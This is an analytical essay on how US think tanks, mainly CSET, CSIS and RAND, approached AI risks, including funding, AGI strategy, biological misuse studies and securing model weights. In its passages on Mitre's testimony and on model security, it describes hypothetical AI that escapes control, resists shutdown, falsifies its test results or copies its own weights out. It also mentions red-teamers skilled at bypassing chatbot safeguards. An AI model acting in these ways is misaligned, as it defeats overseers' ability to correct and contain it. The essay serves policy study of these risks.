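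The other paper, CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy*, by Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen, made "the case for restraint". In foreign policy, restraint is the view that the United States is already very secure, thanks to its position and its nuclear deterrent, and should avoid unnecessary military commitments. Lonergan and Jensen argued that China's pursuit of AI dominance was "not an existential threat". They therefore recommended that Washington worry less about every Chinese advance, invest at home and rely more on trade and diplomacy to secure chips and minerals.

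Their restraint applied to armies and alliances, not to AI development. They favoured looser domestic regulation so that American technology firms could keep growing. "Existential" also meant a threat to the United States rather than to humanity. One paragraph covers computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that AI must remain provably aligned with human preferences, Bostrom's concern about competition without global governance, and AI researcher Yann LeCun's case for open, decentralised development. Lonergan and Jensen did not say which of the three was right, and their recommendations would be much the same without the paragraph.

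### Funders and government readers

The simplest explanation for this emphasis, that think tanks write what their funders want, is hardest to apply to CSET. Open Philanthropy filed CSET's founding grant and two further grants in 2021 under potential risks from advanced AI. If a funder's worries determined a think tank's subjects, accidents and loss of control should have dominated CSET's publications. Instead, CSET's *Research Areas* describes ten lines of work, only one of which is mainly about unreliable and opaque AI systems.

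The goals Open Philanthropy listed for CSET were to assess technology abroad, especially in countries of interest to American policymakers, to write for officials and to prepare people for policy jobs. The work on China was therefore part of what the grant was meant to fund, and Open Philanthropy had not asked for a stream of papers on loss of control. It hoped that a well-advised government would handle AI better over the long run. It also feared that drawing attention to AI and security could bring premature regulation, and CSET's caution reassured it. The 2021 grants were for general support, which left CSET free to choose its subjects.

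The decisions government readers faced explain more. Looking back on its first three years, CSET said its products addressed "pressing policy questions and open decisions". In those years officials had to decide how to support chip factories and what technology to keep from China, but had no comparable decision to make about an AI system that resists shutdown. A centre that wanted officials to use its research therefore had good reason to write about chips.

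But demand cannot explain everything. CSET held its workshop on automated research a year before the AI companies' employees made their appeal, when, by CSET's own account, policymakers hardly discussed the subject. The CSIS paper on restraint had no direct sponsor.

### Staff, data and caution

CSET's founding team suited work on China and cybersecurity. William Hannas had been the CIA's main open-source analyst of Chinese science and technology, and Ben Buchanan and Michael Sulmeyer specialized in cybersecurity. Open Philanthropy considered Jason Matheny, the founding director, unusually attentive to the risks of new technology, but he left in 2021 to join the Biden White House and became head of RAND the next year. Helen Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy and then studied the Chinese AI industry in Beijing. She is the only person who helped write all three of CSET's reports on accidents,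 agents and automated research. CSET's attention to loss of control thus depended heavily on one person's interests, even though a funder who shared them supported the whole institution.

A preference for measurable questions reinforced the effect. CSET keeps nearly 60 datasets, and its analysts can count contracts, patents and workers. In January 2021, CSET estimated the domestic supply of AI talent at 14 million workers, about 9% of American employment in 2018. Nobody had comparable data on AI systems that evade control. When CSET did study automated research, it devoted much of its report to proposing things to measure, such as how companies divide their research spending. This explanation fits CSIS less well, because CSIS also publishes essays on grand strategy, which do not rely on datasets.

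Both centres may also have wanted to avoid association with claims that sounded like science fiction. Arnold and Toner stressed that their accident scenarios used only technology that existed or soon would, and the report on automated research described misalignment as speculative. The texts do not show whether this wording was meant to protect CSET's reputation or to describe the evidence accurately, and many analysts sincerely doubted that AGI was near.

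Finally, some analysts believed that falling behind China was the greater danger. CSIS introduces its AI work by describing a race for dominance, and in 2023 CSET's director, Dewey Murdick, testified to Congress about preventing authoritarian governments from surpassing the United States in AI. That belief surely shaped some of the work. But Arnold and Toner listed competitive pressure among the causes of accidents, and Lonergan and Jensen rejected the idea that Chinese AI threatened America's survival. Lonergan and Jensen still gave the risk of uncontrolled AI only part of one paragraph, because they were asking how AI changes relations between states, a question that presupposes people remain in charge of it.

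## 2022–2025: RAND takes up artificial general intelligence

Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, became president of RAND on 5 July 2022. Four years earlier, Geist and Lohn had left superintelligence out of their RAND paper on nuclear war. Under Matheny, RAND created a division to study threats to civilisation and accepted tens of millions of dollars from donors who worried about advanced AI. In March 2025, the head of that division told a Senate subcommittee that an AI system might one day resist human attempts to turn it off.

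### Matheny and the new division

Matheny came to national security through public health. He was working on HIV prevention in India when he learned that scientists had made the polio virus in a test tube, according to RAND's *'The Future Could Be Brilliant'* (2022), a profile published a month after he started there. He began reading about biotechnology and risk, and wrote to Andrew Marshall, a former RAND researcher who ran the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment. Marshall introduced him to the security world.

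Matheny's priorities as RAND's new president were to make democracies more competitive, prevent technological disaster and counter the declining role of facts in public life. His example of a dangerous technology came from biology rather than AI. He said anyone could synthesise a new virus for $100,000, while a vaccine cost more than $1 billion to develop. He also hoped to be remembered for "reducing the risk of human extinction by .00000001 percent or greater". A reduction of one in ten billion would save, on average, less than one of the eight billion people now alive, so if he meant the figure seriously, he was probably counting future generations too.

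The division he set up, RAND Global and Emerging Risks, covers AI, biological threats, climate change and competition between great powers. Its first director was Jim Mitre, who had spent more than a decade at the Pentagon. He ran the work on the 2018 National Defense Strategy there and later advised the deputy secretary on AI, according to RAND's announcement of his promotion (RAND, 2026). Mitre, who testified to the Senate about AGI, therefore had a background in defence planning rather than alignment research.

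RAND's work on advanced AI developed in its Technology and Security Policy Center. The center's director, Jeff Alstott, testified to a Senate subcommittee about threats from new technology in September 2023. That December, RAND launched a Geopolitics of AGI Initiative, which brought together technologists, diplomats, economists, philosophers and others. Mitre and Predd's *On the Geopolitics of AGI* says they were to answer a single question: how should the US government respond to the potential emergence of AGI?

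The initiative was still part of the Technology and Security Policy Center in September 2025, when it published *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of essays by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). By March 2026 it had become a separate centre. RAND's *Matan Chorev Appointed Vice President and Director* (2026) lists the Center for the Geopolitics of AGI alongside a Center for AI, Security, and Technology, and does not mention the Technology and Security Policy Center. Joel Predd, an engineer, directs the AGI centre.

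By then RAND had promoted Mitre to chief research officer, responsible for setting research priorities across its American operations. Chorev, his successor at the division, came from the State Department's policy planning staff.

### Who paid for it

Clients, usually federal agencies, commission most RAND research, but RAND started the AGI centre's work itself and funds it with operating income and gifts. RAND's *How We're Funded* explains that it uses philanthropy for questions that may be "too big, too complex, or too new" for its clients, and AGI met at least the last of these criteria in 2023.

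The largest known donor was Open Philanthropy, which had also funded CSET. It made its first gift to Matheny's RAND in April 2023 and let him decide how to spend it. Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, funds much of what Open Philanthropy recommends. Its *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research (2024)* explains that Open Philanthropy recommended a later gift because it admired Matheny's work at the intelligence research agency, at CSET and in the White House.

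| Funder | Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | April 2023 | $5.5 million | Training in technology policy, research fund |
| Open Philanthropy | October 2023 | $10.5 million | The same, plus RAND's graduate school and a China centre |
| Open Philanthropy | April 2024 | $2.5 million | Training in technology policy, research fund |
| Open Philanthropy | 2024, probably July | $5 million | Emerging technology |
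| Open Philanthropy | August 2024 | $6 million | Technology and Security Policy Center |
| Open Philanthropy | May 2025 | $2.5 million | The same uses as in October 2023 |
| Open Philanthropy | By May 2024 | $14 million | Biosecurity |
| The Audacious Project | October 2024 | About $38 million, shared with METR | Testing AI for dangerous capabilities |
| Jaan Tallinn | 2025 | $1 million | Technology and Security Policy Center |

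The first six gifts total $32 million, and Open Philanthropy filed them all under potential risks from advanced AI. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* covers the October 2023 gift and lists the three from 2024. The entries for August 2024 and May 2025 are in Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Technology and Security Policy Center* and *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)*. Open Philanthropy made the biosecurity gift separately, again at Matheny's discretion. These figures are roughly consistent with Grantable's *The Rand Corporation*, a compilation of tax filings that shows $39.3 million from Good Ventures in 2023 and 2024, as well as $1 million from Founders Pledge, a charity through which entrepreneurs give.

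The Audacious Project, a funding programme housed at TED, supports Canary, which tests AI models for misuse and for autonomy, meaning what a model could do without human direction. Some of the money therefore bears directly on loss of control. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reports in *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) that its share is about $17 million. The remaining $21 million or so is presumably for RAND. Longterm Wiki's *General support of Technology and Security Policy Center* lists the Tallinn gift. Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, has funded research on extinction risk for many years. RAND names him and Longview, which advises donors on long-term risks, among those who gave at least $100,000 in fiscal year 2025, but it does not publish the individual amounts.

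These sums are modest next to RAND's revenue of more than half a billion dollars a year. But Matheny could spend most of the Open Philanthropy money as he liked, whereas a federal contract pays for an agreed task. A few million dollars in discretionary funds can be more useful for starting a new field of work than a large contract.

### The argument over Biden's AI order

On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order on AI. Its fourth section required companies developing the most powerful general-purpose models to report to the government on their training and the results of safety tests. In December, Politico reported that RAND had played a key part in writing it.

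Politico reported that a senior information scientist and other RAND staff gave the White House "substantial" written drafts and were most involved in the order's fourth section. Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, repeated this account in a hostile letter to Matheny in September 2024. He added that the order contained all six recommendations from Alstott's testimony the month before it was issued.

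Nobody disputes that RAND helped with the executive order, and Matheny had acknowledged it a few days before Biden signed. A RAND spokesperson later described the contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions, which is much less than substantial drafts. In DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023), RAND spokesman Jeffrey Hiday said that RAND exists to research critical topics and share the results. Helping officials with drafting is normal work for a think tank.

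The objection was to the donors. Politico had reported in October that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Fortune (2023) described Open Philanthropy as tied to OpenAI and Anthropic, and reported critics' fears that its network was pushing Washington to focus on long-term risks at the expense of other concerns. Cruz also noted that Anthropic had named Matheny in 2023 as one of five members of the trust that oversees the company, and that Tasha McCauley, an adjunct researcher at RAND, had sat on OpenAI's board until that November. He argued that the order protected established AI companies from competition.

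Some of this criticism is weaker than it sounds. Cruz was wrong to call Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies", since its money came mainly from Moskovitz and Tuna. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is on RAND's list of larger funders for fiscal year 2025, although that list doesn't cover 2023. The order also put its reporting duties on the companies it supposedly favoured. But large companies can bear such duties more easily than small ones, so the suspicion isn't absurd.

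Donors are unlikely to have bought Matheny's opinions, because he spoke about preventing extinction in August 2022, eight months before the first gift, and Open Philanthropy had already backed him at CSET. It is much more likely that the foundation chose someone who shared its concerns and then trusted him to act on them. RAND's assurance that donors have no influence over its findings is compatible with this but does not fully answer the critics, because a donor who picks the right president and gives him a free hand may get the research programme it hoped for without asking for a particular result.

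President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which ended the reporting rules. RAND continued to study AGI under the new administration and published its best-known work on the subject within weeks.

### Five problems

Mitre and Predd published a paper in February 2025 on what AGI would mean for national security, and Mitre presented its argument to the Senate Armed Services Committee's cybersecurity subcommittee on 25 March. In his testimony, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre 2025), he asked the senators what the government would do if an AI company announced a model equal to a million programmers, each as good as the best 1% of humans. He then described five problems that such a system might cause.

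**Wonder weapons.** AGI might suddenly give one country a decisive weapon. Mitre's example was a system so good at finding and exploiting holes in an enemy's computer defences that it could carry out a "splendid first cyber strike", leaving the enemy unable to retaliate through cyberspace. The phrase adapts a Cold War term for a nuclear attack that destroys the other side's arsenal before it can retaliate. A country that believes it can attack without retaliation has a reason to attack early, and a rival that expects this has a reason to act even earlier. Mitre also expected such a weapon to speed up the race and create new proliferation risks.

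The attacker would need a large lead for this to work, because defenders can use similar AI to find and repair the same holes. A country with nuclear weapons could also respond to a cyberattack by other means. In a June 2025 talk to a Pentagon-backed strategic studies programme, Mitre himself acknowledged that no wonder weapon yet existed, according to SMA's summary, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025).

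**Systemic shifts.** AGI might instead change the balance of power gradually, as armed forces learn to use it. Mitre cited the political scientist Michael Horowitz's research on military innovation, which suggests that adopting a technology well matters more than inventing it. Mitre named three balances that could shift: hiding versus finding, precision versus numbers, and central versus local command. Better detection, for example, would hurt countries that rely on mobile missile launchers, and large numbers of cheap drones might defeat a force built around a few very accurate missiles.

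These two problems call for different policies. A government that expects a wonder weapon will want to reach AGI first more than almost anything else. One that expects a slower shift should put more effort into training, purchasing and reorganising its forces, and can worry less about a rival's lead of a few months. The history of military technology supports the slower view, but it may be a poor guide because no earlier technology could do research and write software itself.

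**Empowered non-experts.** Mitre warned that an AI system might act as a "malicious mentor" to someone who wants to build a weapon of mass destruction or dangerous malware. Besides supplying facts, a mentor explains the steps, puts them in context and presumably helps when something goes wrong, which provides much of the expertise that an amateur with a textbook lacks. Mitre cautioned that knowing how to build such a weapon is not the same as building it. But he thought that advances in related fields were making the practical work easier, and that AI agents might carry out some of the tasks themselves.

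**Artificial entities.** Mitre put loss of control in this category. He suggested that an AGI might acquire enough autonomy and agency to count as an independent global actor. He described one with advanced programming skills that could "break out of the box", operate across cyberspace and make far-reaching decisions beyond human control. Such a system could be misaligned and cause unintended harm. In the extreme case, its objectives would give it a reason to resist being turned off.

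That last step summarizes the alignment researchers' argument about instrumental convergence in one sentence. Mitre, a RAND vice-president, supported it with the 2023 Senate testimony of Yoshua Bengio, one of the computer scientists who had signed the extinction statement. Mitre was now presenting the central worry to senators as a planning problem. The harm he described was unintentional, so it did not involve the "Hollywood nightmare" of malevolent machines.

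Even so, the treatment was short, and Mitre did not explain how training might produce the wrong objectives, how likely this was or what could stop the system once it had escaped. "Independent actor" may also be too high a threshold. A model that falsified its own test results inside its developer's data centre would already be hard to correct, long before anyone considered it a participant in world affairs. In the video RAND published with the testimony, Mitre described the break-out but not the misalignment or the resistance to shutdown, so a viewer could easily have missed how this problem differed from a computer virus.

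**Instability.** Countries and companies might blunder into conflict as they race towards AGI. Mitre compared the danger to the nuclear arms race and argued that perceptions could matter as much as the technology. A government that believes its rival is about to gain a decisive advantage may build up its forces or strike first, even if the belief is wrong. Geist and Lohn had made a similar point about AI that tracks missile launchers just well enough to create doubt. Only this one of the five problems could arise even if AGI turned out to be impossible, because leaders would only have to believe in it.

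Mitre warned in his June talk that progress on one problem could make another worse, and it is easy to see how. If the United States hurried to build a wonder weapon before China, it might frighten China into drastic action, and American developers would have less time to check whether their own system was under control. Tight restrictions on access to the best models would hinder would-be terrorists but could also slow adoption by allied armed forces.

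### Planning without a forecast

The case for preparing did not depend on when AGI would arrive. Mitre told the senators that the pace of progress and the shape of a world with AGI were "uncertain and hotly debated", but that AGI was plausible enough, and its consequences profound enough, to justify planning. When Mitre and Predd introduced their initiative's newsletter, they likewise accepted AI that matches or exceeds human abilities as a technically credible possibility, because assuming otherwise would leave the country "intellectually bankrupt" if AGI arrived. In Faggella's *RAND's Joel Predd*, a podcast interview, Predd also advised leaders to treat AGI as credible but deeply uncertain.

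The approach has a long history at RAND, where researchers study decisions under "deep uncertainty", meaning that experts cannot agree on the probabilities. Normally a planner picks the most likely future and designs the best plan for it. Under deep uncertainty, the planner tests each plan against many possible futures and prefers one that does tolerably well in most of them, even if it is the best in none. Mitre and Predd wanted strategies for AGI that were robust in this sense. A government that plans only for AGI within two years may waste a fortune and alarm its rivals needlessly, while one that assumes AGI is thirty years away may have no plan ready if it arrives sooner.

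Mitre proposed three steps the government could take in the meantime. It should learn what the technology can do, since companies rather than the state were developing it. It should give military operators AI to experiment with, and it should look for uses, including possible routes to a wonder weapon. It should also prepare for contingencies, including a loss of control and a Chinese breakthrough that surprised Washington.

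A plan for responding to a loss of control over AI is the kind of measure the Obama White House overlooked in 2016. Preparing one takes few resources and could help a great deal if the fears prove justified.

His other proposals fit the idea of robustness less well. Searching for a wonder weapon is a good hedge if a rival would otherwise find it first, but a poor one if the search itself starts a race. Some choices can't be hedged at all. A government cannot both speed up the development of AGI and slow it down until the safety problems are solved, so at some point it has to judge which danger is greater. The framework lists factors to consider in that judgement but doesn't assign them weights, and Mitre offered no probability for any of the five problems. Without some test of which possibilities are credible, the case for preparing could also apply to almost any imaginable disaster, so for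 AGI it depends heavily on what counts as "technically credible".

Predd and four colleagues returned to these disagreements in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026). They hoped to turn a polarised debate into concrete strategies, and wanted a global security architecture that would keep relations among competing powers stable enough for longer-term preparations. One of the colleagues, Edward Geist, had helped write RAND's 2018 paper on AI and nuclear war.

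## 2023–2026: Biological misuse and model theft as the first accepted risks

Of the five problems Mitre described to the Senate, officials already had some means of tackling only one, the "malicious mentor". In July 2023 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had already told Congress that within two or three years AI might greatly widen the range of people able to carry out a large biological attack, as CNAS's *AI and the Evolution of Biological National Security Risks* (2024) recounts. Biden's executive order on AI covered such dangers that October, and by then RAND researchers were running an experiment to find out whether the fear was justified.

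### A threat with a human enemy

Misuse involves a person with a motive, whom police can watch and arrest, and a kind of weapon that governments have tried to control for decades. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, published in 2025, treats it as a proliferation problem. CSIS argued that Americans have been fairly safe from weapons of mass destruction because such weapons require a lot of money and many experts. The American biological programme of the Second World War employed about 4,500 people. In the 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to make biological weapons with fewer than two dozen technical members, and failed. CSIS feared that AI would further reduce the number of experts needed. An analyst can accept this argument without any opinion on superintelligence, because AI is just one more thing that makes an old weapon easier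 to get.

Biological misuse also fit more clearly within institutions' existing duties than the risk of an AI system resisting correction. The Department of Homeland Security gave the White House a report on AI and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats in April 2024, Axios (2024) reported. Companies that make DNA to order already screened requests for dangerous material. CSIS could therefore recommend better screening by these companies and more testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that evaluates AI models.

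CSET's *Anticipating Biological Risk* found that responsibilities under these arrangements were scattered across departments and that research oversight applied mainly to federally funded work. But think tanks are good at finding gaps in an existing system, and officials are used to filling them.

Concern about biological misuse also had unusually broad political support. CSIS noted that Vice President J.D. Vance distrusted large technology companies' calls for regulation, yet the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 asked for stricter DNA screening and government tests of models. Even Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, who usually opposed AI rules, accepted that biological weapons deserved special attention. The same administration, however, proposed cutting the budgets of CAISI and its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

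### RAND's imaginary attackers

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reports the RAND experiment, a red-team study in which researchers played the enemy. The experiment tested whether a chatbot helps people plan an attack more than the internet already does.

The study used 12 teams of three people, with three teams assigned to each of four scenarios. The scenarios involved a doomsday cult, a domestic terrorist group, a terrorist faction trying to destabilise a region, and a private military company. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and the other two also had one of two chatbots, which the report calls LLM A and LLM B (LLM stands for large language model, the kind of AI behind a chatbot). Each team was meant to include a strategist, someone with experience in biology and someone used to working with language models.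 The teams had seven weeks, and each member could spend up to 80 hours on the plan.

Four biology experts and four security experts then rated the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). The experts who had given a plan its lowest and highest marks explained their reasons to the others before everyone settled on a final score. Mouton and colleagues calculated a plan's overall viability as the geometric mean of its biological and operational scores, which is the square root of their product. A plan rated 1 for biology and 9 for operations would therefore get a 3, rather than the 5 that an ordinary average would give. The lower score makes sense because good logistics cannot make up for biology that does not work.

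Plans made with only the internet averaged 3.52 and those made with a chatbot averaged 3.30, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). Teams using LLM A scored slightly higher than the internet-only teams and teams using LLM B scored somewhat lower, but neither difference was significant. None of the plans was good enough to carry out.

The results of three extra teams, all with chatbots, suggested that who was on a team mattered more than whether it had a chatbot. Two of the teams knew little about biology or language models, and they came last and third from last among all 15. The third, made up of people skilled at getting around chatbots' safeguards, came first with a score of 5.24. Mouton and colleagues attributed this to diligent reading of published research rather than to the chatbot. That score was also not fully comparable with the others, because only four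 experts scored the plan and they skipped the discussion that had lowered the other scores by half a point on average.

With so few teams, the experiment could have detected only a large effect. A rough calculation from the published scores gives a 95% confidence interval from a loss of about 1.2 points to a gain of about 0.8. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Walsh (2024) raised the problem of sample size and objected that RAND had not named the chatbots. Because the teams had only written plans, he also thought RAND overstated the result when it announced that language models do not increase the risk of a biological attack. Mouton and colleagues were more careful in the report itself, limiting their conclusion to the models of summer 2023 and saying they had not measured how far those models were from being useful to an attacker.

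CNAS reached a similar judgement in August 2024 after reviewing existing research. It concluded that AI's effect on biological risk had so far been "marginal" but could become very large. CNAS worried most about models that help users work out why an experiment has failed, which is help a beginner normally gets from a supervisor. It considered precise forecasting futile and named four developments to watch, including better experimental instructions from general-purpose models and automated laboratories that require less skill to use. It recommended regular testing of models and, in the long term, licences for a narrow set of biological design tools if they became dangerous enough. This was a sensible way to plan for a risk of unknown timing, provided that someone monitored those developments.

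### The case that the risk had already risen

During 2025 the developers' own test results became more worrying. CSIS reported that OpenAI's o3 model had outscored 94% of expert virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory work. OpenAI said its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. In an Anthropic trial, one employee using Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 91% on a planning task, above the company's danger threshold of 80%, although the average participant scored below the threshold.

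Brent and McKelvey (2025), both at RAND, went further in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, arguing that models released in 2024 could already guide a motivated person in developing biological weapons. They thought that safety assessments relied too much on tacit knowledge, the skills that people learn by doing and find hard to put into words. A chatbot's written advice is of limited use if biological work depends on such skills. As a counterexample, they cited a Norwegian extremist who had taught himself to make explosives before his 2011 attack. They then questioned three models about producing poliovirus, as a test case, and judged the guidance accurate. In the June 2025 draft, they also objected that the usual tests overlook how much AI might help people who already have training.

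That last objection is a good one, but the rest of the argument is weaker than the title suggests. The explosives case shows that one determined amateur succeeded, but not how many others tried and failed, and evidence from chemistry may not apply to virology. The conversations show what the models could explain, but not how much the models add, because there was no comparison group with only the internet and nobody followed the advice in a laboratory.

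### A trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested that in a real laboratory in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). Between June and August 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked alone on five tasks that together resembled making a virus. The virus was a harmless one that researchers use routinely. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 76 participants to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Each participant had up to 39 four-hour sessions. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

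The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%), a difference well within chance (P = 0.759). On the first core task, growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the others, which just missed the usual threshold for significance. The AI group also got further on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. When they pooled all the tasks in a statistical model after the fact, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have lowered the success rate by about a quarter or more than doubled it.

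The result counts against the idea that mid-2025 models could turn an ordinary student into a capable virologist in eight weeks, but it leaves room for a modest benefit. Hong and colleagues chose the size of the trial expecting about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. Because so few people finished, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing.

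The participants' experience supports the modest interpretation. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. During the trial, the AI group's opinion of the models fell, while the other group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

### Why the studies disagree

The studies measured different things. RAND's teams wrote plans, Brent and McKelvey judged the accuracy of advice, and Hong and colleagues counted finished laboratory work. A model can give accurate advice that a beginner doesn't know how to ask for or can't tell apart from a wrong answer. Good advice can also add little because the same information is online. An expert who asks a model well-phrased questions gets its best answers, but many of the novices never uploaded a photograph of their work.

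Safeguards also differed between the studies. LLM A refused many questions, so the teams using it often went back to web searches. RAND's result therefore partly reflects those refusals. Hong and colleagues removed this obstacle, but their participants still struggled.

The trial's results partly support both sides of the debate over tacit knowledge. More than half of the internet group grew cells without a teacher, although Hong and colleagues had expected that task to depend heavily on skills passed on in person. This helps Brent and McKelvey's argument, though it also suggests that people could already learn such skills fairly well from the internet. But hardly anyone in either group finished all the core tasks, even though participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to acquire materials in secret.

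None of these studies compared trained biologists working in the lab with and without AI, and Brent and McKelvey suspected that earlier tests had missed a danger there. Stronger models have also replaced every model in the trial. Experts convened by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) complained that testing lags behind what the newest models can do. A trial that takes eight weeks to run and six months to publish is a good example of this lag. The evidence up to early 2026 gives much stronger support for preparing for AI-assisted attacks than for saying that they have become likely.

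### Protecting the weights

A company can refuse dangerous requests, watch for suspicious users and close their accounts, but only while it controls the model. It loses that control once someone copies the weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) explained that weights are an attractive target because a thief avoids the cost of training, which is nearly all of the expense. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, while running a model costs a fraction of a cent for roughly a thousand words.

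The work came from RAND's Meselson Center, which studies biological threats, and Matheny co-authored the 2023 interim version. The team interviewed about thirty experts from AI companies, government and the security industry and identified 38 ways to steal weights, in nine categories. Some were ordinary hacking, such as exploiting outdated software or stealing passwords. Others involved compromised suppliers, bribery, extortion, planting a job candidate, or an armed break-in. The team included a method only if it found evidence of real use or experts vouched for it. Because a thief needs only one way in, strong protection against one category does not make up for weakness in another.

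RAND then defined five security levels, each meant to stop a more capable attacker than the one before.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Restricted software access to weights, two independent layers of security |
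| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

The limit on outgoing data is a simple physical measure that can give defenders time to notice a theft. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes. If the hardware lets out no more than one megabyte per second, copying a single terabyte takes over eleven days. Some of the experts considered such limits extremely useful, while others thought them ineffective and too disruptive to legitimate work.

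The experts agreed closely on the lowest two levels and much less on the highest. Some thought SL3 would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a major state. RAND itself judged in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community.

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) took up the highest level, SL5. According to *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, about 50 people from AI companies, data centres, chip suppliers and government are working on a plan that would let American AI companies switch to SL5 within three to six months of deciding to. IST expects that, on the current path, companies will automate AI research before they reach SL5. In May 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published the first revision of a standard for that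 level, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*.

Government interest followed. The agenda for a July 2026 workshop at NIST (2026) lists Lisa Thiergart of the IST task force on SL5 and Jair Aguirre of RAND on a standard for SL3. NIST soon issued draft recommendations on securing AI data centres, and *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, connects them to the AI Action Plan. That summer, RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extended the five levels to the know-how behind AI models. This know-how is harder to guard than weights because an employee can give some of it away in a short conversation.

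By August 2026 RAND had become more optimistic about SL5. Its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes purpose-built SL5 facilities that developers could build with proven technology. This differs from RAND's 2024 assessment partly because the two cover different systems. In 2024 RAND ruled out protecting an internet-connected system with off-the-shelf products, while the new design has limited connections, fixed software and tightly restricted physical access. It is also for running finished models, not training new ones, and RAND recommended detailed design and prototyping as the next step. A government could therefore have a well-protected model for emergencies long before an AI company could do its daily research at the same level of security.

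### The Viral Uplift exercise

RAND also examined how officials might handle a biological disaster that AI helped cause. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten tabletop exercises with 119 participants, including senior officials, analysts and subject experts. In the scenario, a virus designed with AI escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while several states and other groups race to obtain similar weapons.

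Participants disagreed about whether AI makes existing biological threats somewhat worse or changes them fundamentally. They also disagreed about whether to restrict AI models or pursue the groups likely to abuse them, what would justify escalation, and how much scientific and commercial progress to give up for security. Their recommendations depended on how they answered these questions. The laboratory trial bears directly on the first question but does not settle it.

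The participants' highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. This is a good choice under uncertainty because the same system would detect a natural outbreak or an ordinary laboratory leak, and officials don't have to agree about AI to fund it. The participants also wanted closer monitoring of proliferation and more intelligence work. An exercise like this can show which decisions officials find difficult, but not how likely the scenario is.

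### Whether misuse led to loss of control or crowded it out

Familiarity with misuse by terrorists and thieves may have led institutions to take up the risk of AI that escapes control. The best support for this idea comes from model security. The Foresight Institute's *Lisa Thiergart*, a profile of the IST task force's director, says the group aims to keep unsafe models from spreading to hostile states and groups, and to contain loss-of-control risks while researchers work on alignment. MATS's *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, a page from a training programme for AI safety researchers, also mentions hostile states and loss of control together.

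A network that prevents a foreign spy from extracting data also makes it hard for a model to copy itself out. But RAND's list of 38 attack methods doesn't include a model stealing itself, and defenses designed against outside thieves may not stop a system that already has legitimate access. IST therefore had to add to the original framework, but it could start with an existing set of security levels and people who knew how to build secure facilities.

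The dates at RAND do not fit the stepping-stone account very well. Matheny had spoken about extinction in 2022, and RAND launched its AGI initiative in December 2023, a month before it published the final results on attack planning. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reported on an exercise about AI agents outside human control the year before the Viral Uplift report appeared. RAND's work on the two subjects developed at the same time, under the same president and with some of the same donors. It is still plausible, but hard to demonstrate, that the work on misuse made RAND's other AI work more respectable in Washington.

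There is less evidence for the opposite claim, that misuse displaced loss of control. Girven, who works on RAND's exercises, has described how they put officials through scenarios involving both cyberattacks and rogue agents. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes similar exercises with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. CNAS studies both risks in a single project.

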